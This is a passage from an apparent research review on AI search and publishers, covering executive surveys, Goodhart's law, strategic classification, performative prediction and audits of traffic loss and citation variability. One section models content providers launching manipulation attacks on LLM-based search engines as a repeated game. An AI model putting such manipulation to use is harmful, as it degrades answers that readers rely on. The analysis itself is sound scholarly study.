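### What executives expect from AI search

The surveys of AI search cover many more organizations than the ethnographers could visit. For the Reuters Institute's 2026 trends report, Nic Newman surveyed 280 editors, chief executives and digital leaders in 51 countries and territories. On average, they expected visits from search engines to fall by 43% within three years, and about a fifth expected to lose more than three-quarters of those visits. With a 43% fall, a publisher that gets 30% of its visits from search would lose about 13% of its total, and one that gets 70% from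 search would lose about 30%.

A year earlier, *Trends and Predictions 2025* (Newman and Cherubini, 2025) found that 74% of the 326 news leaders surveyed worried about losing search traffic. The surveys asked different questions, so they don't show whether the worry has grown. Neither sample is random. The institute invites senior people, many from Europe and from companies with developed digital businesses, so a small local paper that depends on Google for most of its readers is unlikely to be included.

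The 2026 report gives respondents' plans as net scores, the percentage who intend to do more of something minus the percentage who intend to do less. Original investigations and reporting from the scene scored +91, and analysis and explanation scored +82. Service journalism, such as practical advice, scored −42 and general news scored −38, because many executives expect chatbots to supply both. For distribution, working with AI platforms such as ChatGPT and Gemini scored +61, while traditional search optimization for Google scored −25.

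Executives who expect chatbots to take over practical advice may stop publishing it, and answer engines would then have to draw it from somebody else, perhaps a shop or a marketing firm. But executives also have a reason to keep publishing advice if they want to appear in AI answers, since suppliers recommend clear explanations of common questions. The same company can do both, for instance by cutting its advice desk and hiring someone to rework the old articles. Net scores don't show such combinations. They also count a plan to add one reporter the same as a plan to add fifty.

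There is reason to take these intentions seriously, because before the pivot to video, most of the news leaders the institute surveyed planned to invest in it, and many publishers did. But video promised higher advertising rates. Nearly every editor would like to publish more investigations, but they are expensive and often earn little. Publishers may be more likely to carry out the plan to do less general news, because it saves money.

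Many of the available surveys of marketing and communications staff come from companies that sell GEO software or advice. These companies can most easily reach their own customers, who have already decided to spend money on AI search. Suppose that 10% of businesses buy GEO software, and that 90% of these buyers plan to raise their spending, compared with 20% of other businesses. A survey of customers would give a figure of 90%, while the figure for all businesses would be 27%. Surveying more customers would not reduce the error.

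Universities and public agencies do not appear to have an equivalent of the Reuters Institute's annual survey. For universities, the law school study is the best available guide to how a competitive institution reacts to an outside measure, though it concerns applicants and prestige more than web traffic. It applies poorly to a tax office or a public health agency, which doesn't compete for customers and may welcome a correct AI answer that saves a citizen a visit to its site.

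### From social feeds to AI answers

DiMaggio and Powell expected organizations to grow more alike where a few suppliers control what they need, where goals are ambiguous and where nobody is sure which techniques work. All three conditions hold in AI search, where a few companies run the main engines, their selection rules are hidden, and a citation may bring a publisher many readers or none.

Dependent institutions also get their information from similar intermediaries. Caplan and boyd describe analytics companies that drew data from Facebook and interpreted it for publishers. Facebook bought one of them, CrowdTangle, in 2016. The firms that track brands in AI answers now do comparable work with less data. If a hundred universities buy the same tracker and follow the same advice, their pages could become more alike even if the AI engines don't reward the features they share.

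Law deans had an advantage over these universities. U.S. News published the weights in its formula, so a dean could estimate how another point on the median test score would affect the school's rank. Web editors have no comparable way to estimate the effect of adding a table or changing a headline. This might weaken reactivity, since it is hard to pursue a target without knowing what affects it, or it might strengthen imitation, since copying a rival is the obvious choice when one can't calculate. The fieldwork doesn't settle which effect is larger. Having several engines should help, as having several rankings helped business schools, but it should help publishers less, because many of them still depend on Google far more than on any other engine.

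Citations also affect budgets differently from clicks. A click from Facebook brought a reader to a page with advertisements. An answer engine can use the page without sending the reader there, so a site funded by advertising may earn nothing from being cited. A museum can still sell a ticket to someone who read about it in ChatGPT, and a university can gain an applicant. Managers at such institutions therefore have more reason than publishers to set targets for citations, even though most of the fieldwork on audience metrics comes from newsrooms.

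Staff may also care less about the new numbers. The Paris journalists took clicks seriously because they saw them as a sign of readers, whereas a citation count mainly records what an engine selected. Most writers cannot watch citations change minute by minute, as they could watch clicks on Chartbeat. AI visibility figures may therefore matter more at first to managers and specialists than to writers. Judging by the Times, a GEO specialist with the only login to the dashboard could choose which figures colleagues hear about, and when.

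## Formal models of optimizing for a hidden rule

Law school deans could read the weights used in their ranking, but web editors have to guess at the weights an answer engine uses. To measure the effect of this difference, a researcher would need to compare two newsrooms that are identical except that only one knows the rule. A mathematical model makes that comparison possible, but its conclusions apply to a real publisher only as far as its assumptions do.

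### Four ways a measure fails

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four failures that people usually lump together. In its basic setup, someone cares about a goal G but can see only a measure M, and keeps whatever scores above some threshold on M.

*Regressional* Goodhart can arise from noise alone. If M equals G plus a random error, the highest-scoring items owe part of their scores to luck. Suppose a publisher uses its most-cited explainers as models for the rest, and luck accounts for half the variation in citations. If quality and luck both follow normal distributions, a page with 20 more citations than average owes about 10 of them to luck. The chosen pages are still better than average, but by less than the publisher would infer from the dashboard.

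*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a proxy beyond the range in which anyone observed its relationship to the goal. Articles with three statistics may inform readers better than articles with none, but an article with forty may be unreadable.

In *causal* Goodhart, someone acts on the measure in a way that breaks its link to the goal. For example, health desks that regularly check their pages also change the date at the top, so pages with recent dates tend to be more accurate. If a manager has staff change the dates without checking the pages, a recent date no longer indicates accuracy.

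*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another party with different aims. For example, if an engine treats agreement among many sites as a sign of truth, a seller of supplements can set up twenty sites that make the same claim.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form occurs depends on how often there are very large gaps between the measure and the goal. A citation count that is slightly off for every page may therefore be safer than one that is right for most pages and wildly wrong for a few, because a publisher that pushes hard for citations will end up with the pages whose counts are wildly wrong.

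### Changing to meet a known rule

*Strategic classification* is the study of decision rules when the people judged change themselves to get a better result. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe it as a game. One player, the Jury, publishes a rule f that gives +1 to anyone it accepts and −1 to anyone it rejects. The other, the Contestant, has features x and can change them to x′ at a cost c(x, x′). The Contestant chooses the x′ that maximizes

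f(x′) − c(x, x′).

Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so someone facing rejection changes if they can gain acceptance by giving up less than 2. Someone already above the acceptance threshold does nothing.

Hardt and colleagues describe a school that notices children from homes with many books do better. If it admits pupils on that basis, parents can buy books they never read. The school can respond by requiring more books. Suppose that pupils from homes with at least 50 books deserve a place, and that any family would buy up to 40 more to get one. If the school requires 90, it admits exactly the pupils it wanted, but a family that already had 60 books must buy 30 useless ones.

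That burden can fall unevenly. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) shows that an institution that makes its rule harder to game also widens the gap between what disadvantaged and advantaged groups must spend to satisfy the rule. A local newspaper without a web team would probably pay more than a national publisher for the same formatting.

The Jury's problem can also be too hard to solve. Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods for some simple kinds of cost, but proved that for costs in general even a near-best rule is computationally hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves a similar result for finding a rule that is only locally best. Both hardness results are worst-case, so they don't show that any particular engine's problem is hard.

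### Improvement or gaming

In that game, the Jury wants to judge people as they were before they changed, so every change counts as gaming, even if a publisher improves its page. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) allows for real improvement. In its model, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several activities. The evaluator sees only the resulting features and wants a rule that leads the agent to choose the useful activity.

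Their example is a student who can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework. The same numbers work for a publisher. Suppose an engine scores a page on how clearly it answers a question and how many other sites refer to it. An hour of reporting raises both features by 2. An hour of formatting raises only clarity, by 3, and an hour of trading links raises only references, by 3. To match one hour of reporting, the publisher would need 40 minutes of formatting and 40 minutes of trading links, or 80 minutes in all. Reporting is the faster way to raise both, so the engine can reward it by weighting the two features equally.

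Now suppose formatting and trading links each raise their feature by 5 an hour. The publisher can match an hour of reporting with 48 minutes of these activities and use the other 12 to raise its score further. No rule that rewards higher features can then make reporting worthwhile. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this substitution test determines in general whether any such rule can encourage the desired effort, and that if one can, a simple weighted sum can too.

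The result holds only if the evaluator knows how effort turns into features and the useful effort shows up in features the evaluator can see. News often fails the second condition, because a careful investigation and a confident fabrication can look the same on the page, at least until somebody checks. The model also assumes that agents care only about the score, so its predictions are too pessimistic for a public health agency with a legal duty to issue warnings, or a reporter who would be ashamed to publish an unchecked story.

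### The price of opacity

Companies often defend secrecy as protection against gaming. Hardt and colleagues called it "not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can learn them from decisions. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, worked out what happens when outsiders learn the rule imperfectly. In their main example, a bank applies a rule f without publishing it. Applicants form a guess, f̂, from the loans they have seen others get or fail to get, and change themselves to suit the guess. The *price of opacity* is

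err(f, f̂) − err(f, f).

The first term is the share of applicants the bank misjudges when they respond to their guess about the rule, and the second is the share it misjudges when they know the rule. If the difference is positive, the bank would make fewer mistakes by publishing the rule.

A slightly wrong guess about the rule can cause many deserving applicants to be rejected. In one of their tests, applicants' quality follows a standard normal distribution, and everyone above 0 deserves a loan. Each unit of apparent improvement costs 1, so people will pay for up to 2 units, and a bank that expects this sets its cutoff at about 2. If applicants know the cutoff, the deserving ones reach it and the others find it too expensive. If they all believe the cutoff is 1.9, deserving applicants who start below 1.9 improve only to that point, and those already between 1.9 and 2 don't change. The bank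 rejects both groups, which make up about 48% of all applicants. A guess of 2.1 would do much less damage, because it would discourage only the deserving applicants between 0 and 0.1, about 4% of the total.

In the experiment, each applicant guessed the rule from their own random sample of past decisions. The price of opacity was about 0.5 when each applicant saw only a few decisions, and it leveled off at about 0.3 once each had seen around 100. With 20,222 loan records from the lending site Prosper, it fell from about 9 percentage points to about 4 and stayed there even when each applicant had seen 4,096 decisions. The records were real, but Ghalme and colleagues computed the applicants' responses.

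The paper also proves that secrecy must reduce the bank's accuracy whenever the share of people whose result changes because of the wrong guess is more than twice the bank's error rate under full disclosure. Everyone in that group would be accepted under a public rule but is rejected under a secret one. Secrecy therefore improves the bank's accuracy only if most of them didn't deserve acceptance, which can happen.

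The result depends on the bank raising its cutoff because it expects applicants to know its rule, and then hiding the rule from them. A bank that could predict their wrong guesses could correct for them. It isn't publicly known whether any answer engine sets its rules the way the model's bank does. An engine also has a limited number of citations to give, so if every publisher misreads the rule in the same way, it will still cite some of them, whereas a bank can reject every applicant.

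Ghalme and colleagues also used Prosper's social network to show that secrecy did more harm to applicants with few connections, who had fewer decisions to learn from. This finding probably carries over better to institutions. A chain that owns 200 news sites can compare results across all of them, while an independent local paper sees only its own.

### Ten hours in a newsroom

An invented example shows when secrecy helps readers and when it hurts them. A publisher has ten spare hours. Each hour of reporting adds 3 to the value readers get and 3 to the engine's actual score. Each hour of formatting adds nothing for readers and 2 to the score. The publisher cannot see the score and relies on a dashboard that wrongly shows each hour of formatting adding 4.

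The publisher spends ten hours on formatting and expects a score of 40. It scores 20, and readers get a value of 0. Ten hours of reporting would have scored 30 and given readers a value of 30. The engine's rule rewards reporting more than formatting, so the operator would have helped both the publisher and its readers by disclosing it. The publisher may never find out, because the dashboard still displays 40.

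The outcome changes with the weights. In the table, reporting stays at 3, while what formatting really earns and what the dashboard shows it earning vary. A publisher that knows the rule chooses formatting if the true figure is above 3, and one that has only the dashboard applies the same test to the dashboard's figure.

| True score per hour of formatting | Dashboard's figure | Secret rule: score / value | Public rule: score / value | Effect of secrecy |
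|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 20 / 0 | 30 / 30 | Wastes effort |
| 2 | 2 | 30 / 30 | 30 / 30 | None |
| 5 | 4 | 50 / 0 | 50 / 0 | None |
| 5 | 2 | 30 / 30 | 50 / 0 | Protects quality |

Secrecy protects quality only when the rule is bad and the publisher hasn't noticed. This protection is fragile because the publisher scores 20 points lower than it could. A rival that tries formatting for a week and discovers the true reward can overtake the publisher, and others will copy the rival. The operator would do better to cut the reward for formatting below 3, if it can. By Kleinberg and Raghavan's test, the operator cannot do this if both activities raise the same feature and formatting raises it faster.

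The all-or-nothing choices come from assuming that every hour is worth the same. If the first hour of formatting earned 5 and each later hour 2, an informed publisher would format for one hour and report for nine, for a score of 32 and a value of 27. Some formatting also helps readers, for example by making a drug dose easier to find. A publisher may also be wrong about more than the weights. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends this kind of model to agents who may not know how changing one feature affects another, such as an editor who can't tell whether a new table will also bring in links.

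### Retraining on data the last model shaped

So far the rule has stayed fixed, but developers retrain their models. The new data may include pages that publishers wrote to suit the previous model, and the clicks those pages drew. *Performative prediction* is prediction in which deploying a model changes the data it will later meet. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that appear once people respond to it. Each retraining chooses

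θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θₜ).

A model is *stable* if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model back. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β.

Here ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes, γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from its best settings, and β measures how strongly a change in the data or the settings can alter the slope of the loss. Retraining converges to a stable model if people react mildly enough to model changes and the loss rises sharply enough around the best settings. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is one half, five rounds remove about 97% of the distance.

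If the ratio is 1 or more, retraining may never settle. In a simple example, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts one half or more, and 1 whenever it predicts less. Predicting 0 produces an outcome of 1, so the model is retrained to predict 1, which produces an outcome of 0, and so on. An engine could get into a similar cycle if it rewarded question-and-answer sections until everyone added them, then stopped rewarding them until publishers lost interest and the sections became informative again.

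A stable model does not necessarily have the lowest possible error. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic works for an engine that predicts whether readers will find a page useful. Suppose that 70% of readers would find pages with tables useful if the engine had no influence on them, and that every 10 points by which the prediction differs from 50% moves that share 2 points in the same direction. The stable prediction is then 75%, because 75% of readers find the pages useful when the engine predicts 75%. Yet the engine would have a slightly lower average squared error if it predicted 83%, although only 77% would then find the pages useful, because readers' reactions would be more uniform and so easier to predict.

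Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable model and the one with the lowest error lie close together when people react weakly to the model. But both can be bad for readers, because the loss measures only prediction error. Suppose the engine in the ten-hour example gives formatting a weight of 5, and every publisher stops reporting. Developers then retrain on clicks. The data contain no reported articles, so developers can't learn from them that readers would have preferred some. Retraining can produce the same rule indefinitely, while the value to readers stays at zero. Unlike model collapse, which comes from training on text that models wrote, this can happen even if people write every page.

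Retraining is guaranteed to settle only if the loss has a single, well-defined lowest point, and the losses of large neural networks generally don't. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the theory by letting the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its internal settings. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whenever developers deploy it. That assumption is harder to fix for news, because a publisher that has dismissed its investigative team can't rebuild it within a week of the engine returning to an earlier version.

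### Competing creators

A publisher's best choice also depends on what its rivals do. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Hu, 2025) models two content providers that decide in each period whether to manipulate an engine's ranking. An attack costs c and succeeds with probability p. If neither attacks, they share the market equally, and if only one attack succeeds, that attacker takes the whole market. If both succeed, they share a market worth a fraction β of its former value, because the engine's answers have become worse. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each gains by attacking first, but both lose if both attack.

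Suppose each holds back until the other attacks, and then attacks in every later period. Hu shows that restraint pays if

δ ≥ (p − 2c) / (p + (1 − β)p²),

where δ is the weight a provider gives to the next period's profit compared with this period's. More expensive attacks always make restraint easier. Less effective attacks can make it harder. Take β = 0.4 and a cost equal to one-tenth of the success probability. If attacks succeed 90% of the time, restraint requires a δ of at least 0.52. If a defense cuts their success to 30%, it requires 0.68. A provider with a δ of 0.6 would therefore refrain from the strong attack but launch the weak one, which costs less and does less harm to the market both will have to share afterwards.

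Hu assumes that each provider can see whether the other attacked, but acknowledges that real providers see only signs such as rankings and citations, which would make restraint harder to sustain. The model also treats what the two providers sell as perfect substitutes, which fits two shops selling the same camera but is a poor fit for a newspaper with an exclusive story. The payoffs don't account for the effects on readers. This omission matters because Hu suggests designing engines so that their answers become much worse when everyone manipulates them, which would give providers more to lose. If the question is about a drug dose, those worse answers could harm patients.

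An operator can instead reward good content. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engines* (2026) models a repeated game between a platform and its creators, and finds that conventional defenses can lead to an inert outcome. It proposes a rule that penalizes suspicious manipulation and rewards factual substance that sources support. In simulations, creators made more substantive rewrites and the engine gave better answers, while creators' exposure stayed within five points in all nine settings. The model has one platform and one pool of creators, so nobody can leave for a competitor. The rule could also work against original reporting if the platform looks for support in existing pages, because no existing page supports the first report of a scandal.

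Creators also need a reason to keep producing. Martinez describes a model by Yihang Wu and colleagues, *Do AI overviews benefit search engines?* (2026), in which creators compete and the search engine weighs users' experience against citations, creators' effort and compensation. Under its assumptions, citing and paying creators can sustain their effort. But citations bring few readers to publishers that depend on advertising. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) followed 900 US adults for a month and found that people clicked any of the cited sources in only about 1% of visits to AI Overviews.

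Payment could make up for missing clicks, but it matters what the payment buys. In *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026), each creator makes something by hand at a cost, uses generative AI, or leaves the platform. The model represents content as a point in a space of tastes, so AI output can replace a creator's work if it is close enough to what consumers like. That assumption may be reasonable for wallpaper designs or background music, but it fails for a report from a council meeting, because an AI-written article of the right type and tone is worthless if nobody attended the meeting.

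## Audits of AI search: traffic, citations and reported numbers

In the formal models, creators know how many readers they have, but real publishers have to estimate how many they lose to AI answers, mostly from figures supplied by Google or by companies that sell advice about AI search. Researchers can check some of these figures by auditing the engines, that is, measuring their behavior from outside. The best audits show that AI answers reduce clicks to websites, though probably not by enough to explain the whole fall in publishers' search traffic.

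### How many clicks AI answers take

Publishers' traffic from Google Search fell 40% year over year, according to Chartbeat (Southern, 2026, *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers*). The online publisher Ziff Davis reported that its referrals from unpaid Google results fell about 37% (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*). Chartbeat figures also show that search engines' share of North American publishers' pageviews has fallen to 12% (Southern, 2026, *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers*), but a falling share doesn't necessarily mean less search traffic. If search keeps sending a site 15,000 pageviews a month while the site's total grows from 100,000 to 125,000, the share falls from 15% to 12%.

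None of these figures shows what caused the decline. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested one possible cause with a randomized experiment. They recruited 1,065 desktop Chrome users in the United States, who installed an extension that recorded their searches for two weeks in early 2026. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 of them. For another 374, it removed AI Overviews and moved the ordinary results up to fill the space, a change that hardly any of them noticed.

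PPC Land (2026) reports the figures from the paper's June revision. On searches that triggered an overview, people who saw it made 0.37 clicks on unpaid links per search, about 40% fewer than the 0.62 among people who had it hidden. The share of these searches without any such click was 73% when the overview was shown and 54% when it was hidden. On searches that triggered no overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, which suggests that the extension did not change behavior in some other way.

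When the extension hid the overview, it also moved every link up the page. The 40% therefore includes both readers whom the answer satisfied and readers who never scrolled down to the links. The loss occurred only when the overview was at the top of the page, as it was in 87% of cases. When it was lower, clicks hardly differed between the groups. Google chooses where to put each overview, and may put it lower on searches where people were going to click anyway, so this pattern does not establish that position matters more than the answer.

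The 40% also applies only to searches with an overview, which made up about 41% of the total. People made about 0.63 clicks on each of the other searches, so the average for all searches was

with overviews: 0.41 × 0.37 + 0.59 × 0.63 ≈ 0.523

without overviews: 0.41 × 0.62 + 0.59 × 0.63 ≈ 0.626.

On these figures, overviews reduce websites' unpaid clicks by about 16%, well short of the 40% decline in Chartbeat's data. Even 16% is too high for this comparison, because Chartbeat compared 2026 with 2025, when Google was already showing overviews, and only their growth since then could have contributed to the decline. The Pew Research Center found overviews on 18% of searches in March 2025. If Google had raised that share to 41% in a year, clicks would have fallen by about 10%. This estimate is rough because the two samples differ and the experiment left out phones. Overviews may also reduce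 clicks to news and advice sites more than to the average site.

Pew's study, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, recorded what people did without changing what they saw. People clicked a search result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session on 26% of visits to pages with an overview and 16% of visits to pages without one. Overviews appear more often on long queries and questions, where people may click less anyway, so the researchers also fitted a model that accounted for the wording of the query and each person's habits. In the raw figures, the odds of a click were 51% lower with an overview. In the model, they were 44% lower for a five-word query that has no verb and isn't phrased as a question. Wording and habits therefore explain little of the gap. However, the researchers collected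 the results pages in April, after the browsing had taken place, and Google may have shown overviews on different searches by then.

Google disputed Pew's methods, and Nick Fox, a vice president there, questioned studies of falling traffic in general. Liz Reid, who runs Google's search products, argued that overviews mainly absorb shallow visits and that the remaining clicks are of higher quality. If that were right, hiding the overviews should have brought back many shallow visits. But in their revised paper, Agarwal and Sen found that hiding them made no difference in how often people returned to the results, left within ten seconds or stayed to read. They didn't measure subscriptions or purchases, so Reid could still be right about those. People did not search more when they saw overviews, at least within two weeks, and they were no more satisfied.

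*Surviving the clickpocalypse*, by Scrunch, a company that sells AI-search services, found that about 20% of news searches with an overview led to a publisher's site, compared with 30% of those without. It offers a different defense, attributing most of the gap to the kinds of searches on which Google shows overviews. The randomized experiment rules out this explanation for searches in general, because it compared searches of the same kind with and without an overview, but it did not report a separate result for news.

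### What Wikipedia and ChatGPT add

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, publishes the number of visits that search engines send to each article every month. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses these counts to measure what happened when Google gave overviews to all US users in May 2024. Google had not made overviews the default in Germany or France by the end of the study period in December 2024, so the researchers could compare about half a million English articles with their German versions, and a similar number with their French versions.

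After the launch of AI Overviews, average monthly search visits per article fell from 4,222 to 3,559 (15.7%) for the English articles and from 624 to 557 (10.8%) for their German versions. The English articles kept 84.3% of their search traffic and the German ones 89.2%, a ratio of 0.945, so English traffic fell about 5.5% relative to German. Relative to French, it fell 4.8%. Someone who looked only at the English articles would have attributed the whole 15.7% fall to AI Overviews, nearly three times the estimate from the German comparison.

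The 5.5% loss is much smaller than the experiment's 40%, partly because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If the whole loss occurred there, it would be about 14% of US search visits, close to the 16% that the experiment implies for all searches. The US loss was probably smaller than 14%, because Google extended overviews to other countries during 2024. The method also assumes that English and German readers would have changed their habits in the same way without overviews. If Americans took up ChatGPT faster than Germans did, ChatGPT caused some of the 5.5% loss.

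AI answers don't hurt every site. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study in which Reddit's communities gained comments and commenters after AI overviews arrived, perhaps because overviews often cite Reddit. Some losses also have causes other than AI. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that news publishers lost direct visits as well as search visits after May 2024, and overviews are unlikely to divert readers who type in a newspaper's address. Google also changed its ranking system that August. In Chartbeat's 2026 figures, however, direct traffic was growing while search traffic fell faster, which fits a problem specific to search.

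Websites can lose readers when people use ChatGPT instead of Google, because ChatGPT sends fewer of them to outside sites. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, tracked the desktop browsing of US households from October 2024 to July 2025. Users visited an outside site in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and after 31.1% of Google queries. This gap overstates what a publisher loses when a reader switches, because many ChatGPT sessions involve tasks such as drafting or calculation that would not have led to a newspaper visit. Sites that depend on advertising received a smaller share of ChatGPT's referrals than of Google's, while reference and technical sites received a larger share.

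Households that started using ChatGPT searched more at first. Five to seven months later, their use of Google, Bing and Yahoo had fallen by about 39% of its earlier average. But people choose when to start using ChatGPT, and they may already be changing how they search when they do. OpenAI provided a better test in February 2025, when it opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. Shi and colleagues found no clear change in ordinary searching overall, but a 36% fall among households that had searched little before. This suggests that ChatGPT replaces some searches, though the households most affected were those that sent websites the fewest visits.

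Publishers can't see most of AI search's effect on their traffic in their own statistics. Chatbots supplied less than 1% of pageviews, according to Chartbeat figures reported by PPC Land. According to Scrunch, when people visited a news site after a conversation with an AI assistant, only 1.1% of those visits were recorded as AI referrals. Many of those people would have visited anyway, since someone who asks ChatGPT about the news is probably interested in it. But the referral count still misses anyone who reads a newspaper's name in an answer and types it into the browser.

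### Fifty weeks of wrong impressions

From May 13, 2025 to April 27, 2026, Search Console misreported impressions, the number of times sites appeared in Google's results. Google's *Data anomalies in Search Console* attributes this to a logging error and says clicks were unaffected. A spokesperson confirmed that the tool had reported too many impressions, according to PPC Land.

Suppose a page appeared 1,000 times in search results and drew 50 clicks, a click-through rate of 5%. If Search Console reported 1,500 impressions, the rate would have looked like 3.3%, a drop of a third, even though the number of clicks hadn't changed. Average position could be distorted too. If the 1,000 real impressions were at position 4 and the 500 false ones at position 40, the reported average would be 16 instead of 4. Google's first notice, on April 3, said that metrics other than impressions were unaffected.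 Search Engine Roundtable's *GSC Logging Error Yielded Inflated Impressions Since May 2025* (2026) pointed out that this made little sense, because the other metrics depend on impressions. Google later added click-through rate and average position to the notice.

Around the time of the error, search consultants had noticed that many sites' impressions were rising while their clicks fell, which they called the "great decoupling". Most of them blamed AI Overviews. An error that inflated impressions would by itself have produced the rise in impressions, but not the fall in clicks.

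The Search Console error can't have produced the reported fall in clicks, because it didn't affect click counts. Pew collected its browsing data two months before the error began, and neither Pew nor Agarwal and Sen used Search Console. The marketing firm Ahrefs had already estimated in April 2025 that overviews cut clicks to top-ranking pages by 34.5%. The belief that AI answers reduce clicks therefore doesn't depend on the faulty numbers, though some later estimates of the size of the effect may. The agency Seer Interactive reported that click-through rates on searches with overviews fell 61% between June 2024 and September 2025. If Seer took its impression counts from Search Console, its data for the last four months of that period were unreliable.

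Nobody outside Google knows how large the inflation was. The consultant Brodie Clark, who drew attention to the problem before Google did, found the strangest figures in product listings on desktop computers. One site owner saw impressions there rise by 300% to 400% in late March 2026, with no extra clicks. But *Google Search Console Fixed The 50 Week Data Logging Issue* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026) reports that another consultant, Glenn Gabe, checked several accounts after Google announced the fix and saw no change in impressions. Seer Interactive (2026) found that click-through rates on searches without overviews rose from 2.8% to 3.2% during 2025, which is hard to reconcile with heavy inflation everywhere. The error may have badly misled some shops while barely affecting many newspapers. It is also harder to isolate because Google began adding AI Mode's figures to Search Console's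 totals in June 2025, five weeks after the error started.

The episode invites comparison with Facebook's faulty average viewing time.

| | Facebook's average viewing time | Google's impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Total time divided by too few viewers | A logging error that Google has not explained further |
| Duration | About 27 months, from May 2014 to August 2016 | 50 weeks |
| Size | 60–80% according to Facebook, 150–900% according to advertisers | Undisclosed |
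| Disclosure | A help-center note, then a newspaper report a month later | A help-page notice, after a consultant reported odd figures |
| Known consequences | A lawsuit settled for $40 million and a disputed part in layoffs | Misleading reports to clients and unreliable comparisons between years |

Facebook's error made video on Facebook look more attractive than it was, so advertisers could plausibly claim that it had led them to spend more. Google's error exaggerated how often a site appeared, which would please a manager who had set a target for visibility, but it also made the site's headlines look weak. An editor who saw a rate of 3.3% instead of 5% might have rewritten headlines that were working well. If the editor did so in April 2026, the rewrite would have seemed a success, because the rate would have climbed back to 5% as Google repaired the tool. Google has not corrected the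 old data, so comparisons with the previous year will remain unreliable until late April 2027.

### Asking the same question twice

An institution that wants to know how often AI answers cite it can also query the engines itself, or pay a tracker to do so, but the same question rarely gets the same answer. For *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) ran 32 German-language prompts about phone plans, laptops, running shoes and house sales through ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode on 45 or 46 days early in the year. They compared the cited sources using Jaccard similarity, the number of sources that two answers share divided by the number that appear in either. Two answers that each cite ten sources and share five score 5/15, or 0.33.

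The average score between consecutive days ranged from 0.34 to 0.42 across the four subjects. The researchers describe a score of 0.35 as meaning that roughly 65% of sources change overnight. That percentage is a share of both days' sources combined, so it overstates how many of the first day's sources disappear. If both answers cite the same number of sources, about half of the first day's sources remain on the second day.

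Schulte and colleagues then repeated each prompt up to ten times within 24 hours. The scores were almost the same, between 0.32 and 0.43, so most of the day-to-day change seems to come from chance in how the engine searches and writes rather than from new pages or new rules. A publisher that gains a citation the day after editing a page therefore has very little evidence that the edit caused it.

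They recommend at least seven runs per prompt per day to estimate how often an engine mentions a brand. That advice is too optimistic. If an engine mentions a brand in half of its answers and the runs are independent, the standard error of a seven-run estimate is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 7) ≈ 0.19.

The paper reports 0.081. Its appendix makes it possible to account for the difference. Schulte and colleagues averaged the error over 1,216 combinations of engine, prompt and brand, and engines mentioned many of these brands almost always or almost never, which makes them easier to estimate. The average error of a single run was 0.37 instead of 0.5, and

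0.37 / √7 ≈ 0.14.

The rest of the gap comes from how they sampled. They repeatedly picked seven of the same ten runs of each prompt, so every sample contained most of the data they were checking it against. The standard correction for this is √((10 − 7) / (10 − 1)), or about 0.58, which reduces an error of 0.14 to 0.081. By this method, ten runs would have an error of zero. The paper acknowledges that the real error would be "somewhat higher", but for seven new runs it would be about 70% higher. To get the error down to 0.10, a tracker would need about 14 runs for the average brand and 25 for a brand that appears half the time.

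The difference matters to anyone who reads a weekly report. Suppose an engine has a constant 50% chance of mentioning a museum when asked a certain question, and a tracker asks the question seven times a week. In about 23% of weeks, the tracker will find the museum in two answers or fewer, and in another 23%, in five or more. A manager could easily conclude that the museum's visibility had fallen sharply and then risen sharply when it hadn't changed.

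Asking many different questions makes the overall figure more precise, but may still not be enough to rank two sites. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) sent 200 queries about running gear to OpenAI's search. Tom's Guide received about 9.5% of the citations (95% confidence interval 5.5% to 12.5%) and Runner's World about 6% (4% to 8%). Sielinski concludes that the two sites are statistically tied. That goes slightly too far, since two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the sites is real. A rough calculation from these intervals puts the gap at about 1.7 standard errors, which is suggestive but inconclusive. When Sielinski repeated the queries every ten minutes for about four hours, Tom's Guide stayed ahead across the 25 batches with 9.4% to 12.5% of the citations, which makes its lead fairly clear.

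Gemini cited sources more consistently than any other engine in the Swiss study by Schulte and colleagues, with an average score of 0.51, but least consistently in Sielinski's, with medians of about 0.3. The studies used different languages and questions, and Sielinski compared whole websites. Schulte and colleagues also collected answers from the web pages that ordinary users see, while Sielinski's answers came at least partly through interfaces meant for software. When a dashboard rates an engine as "stable", the rating may therefore depend on how the dashboard's answers were collected.

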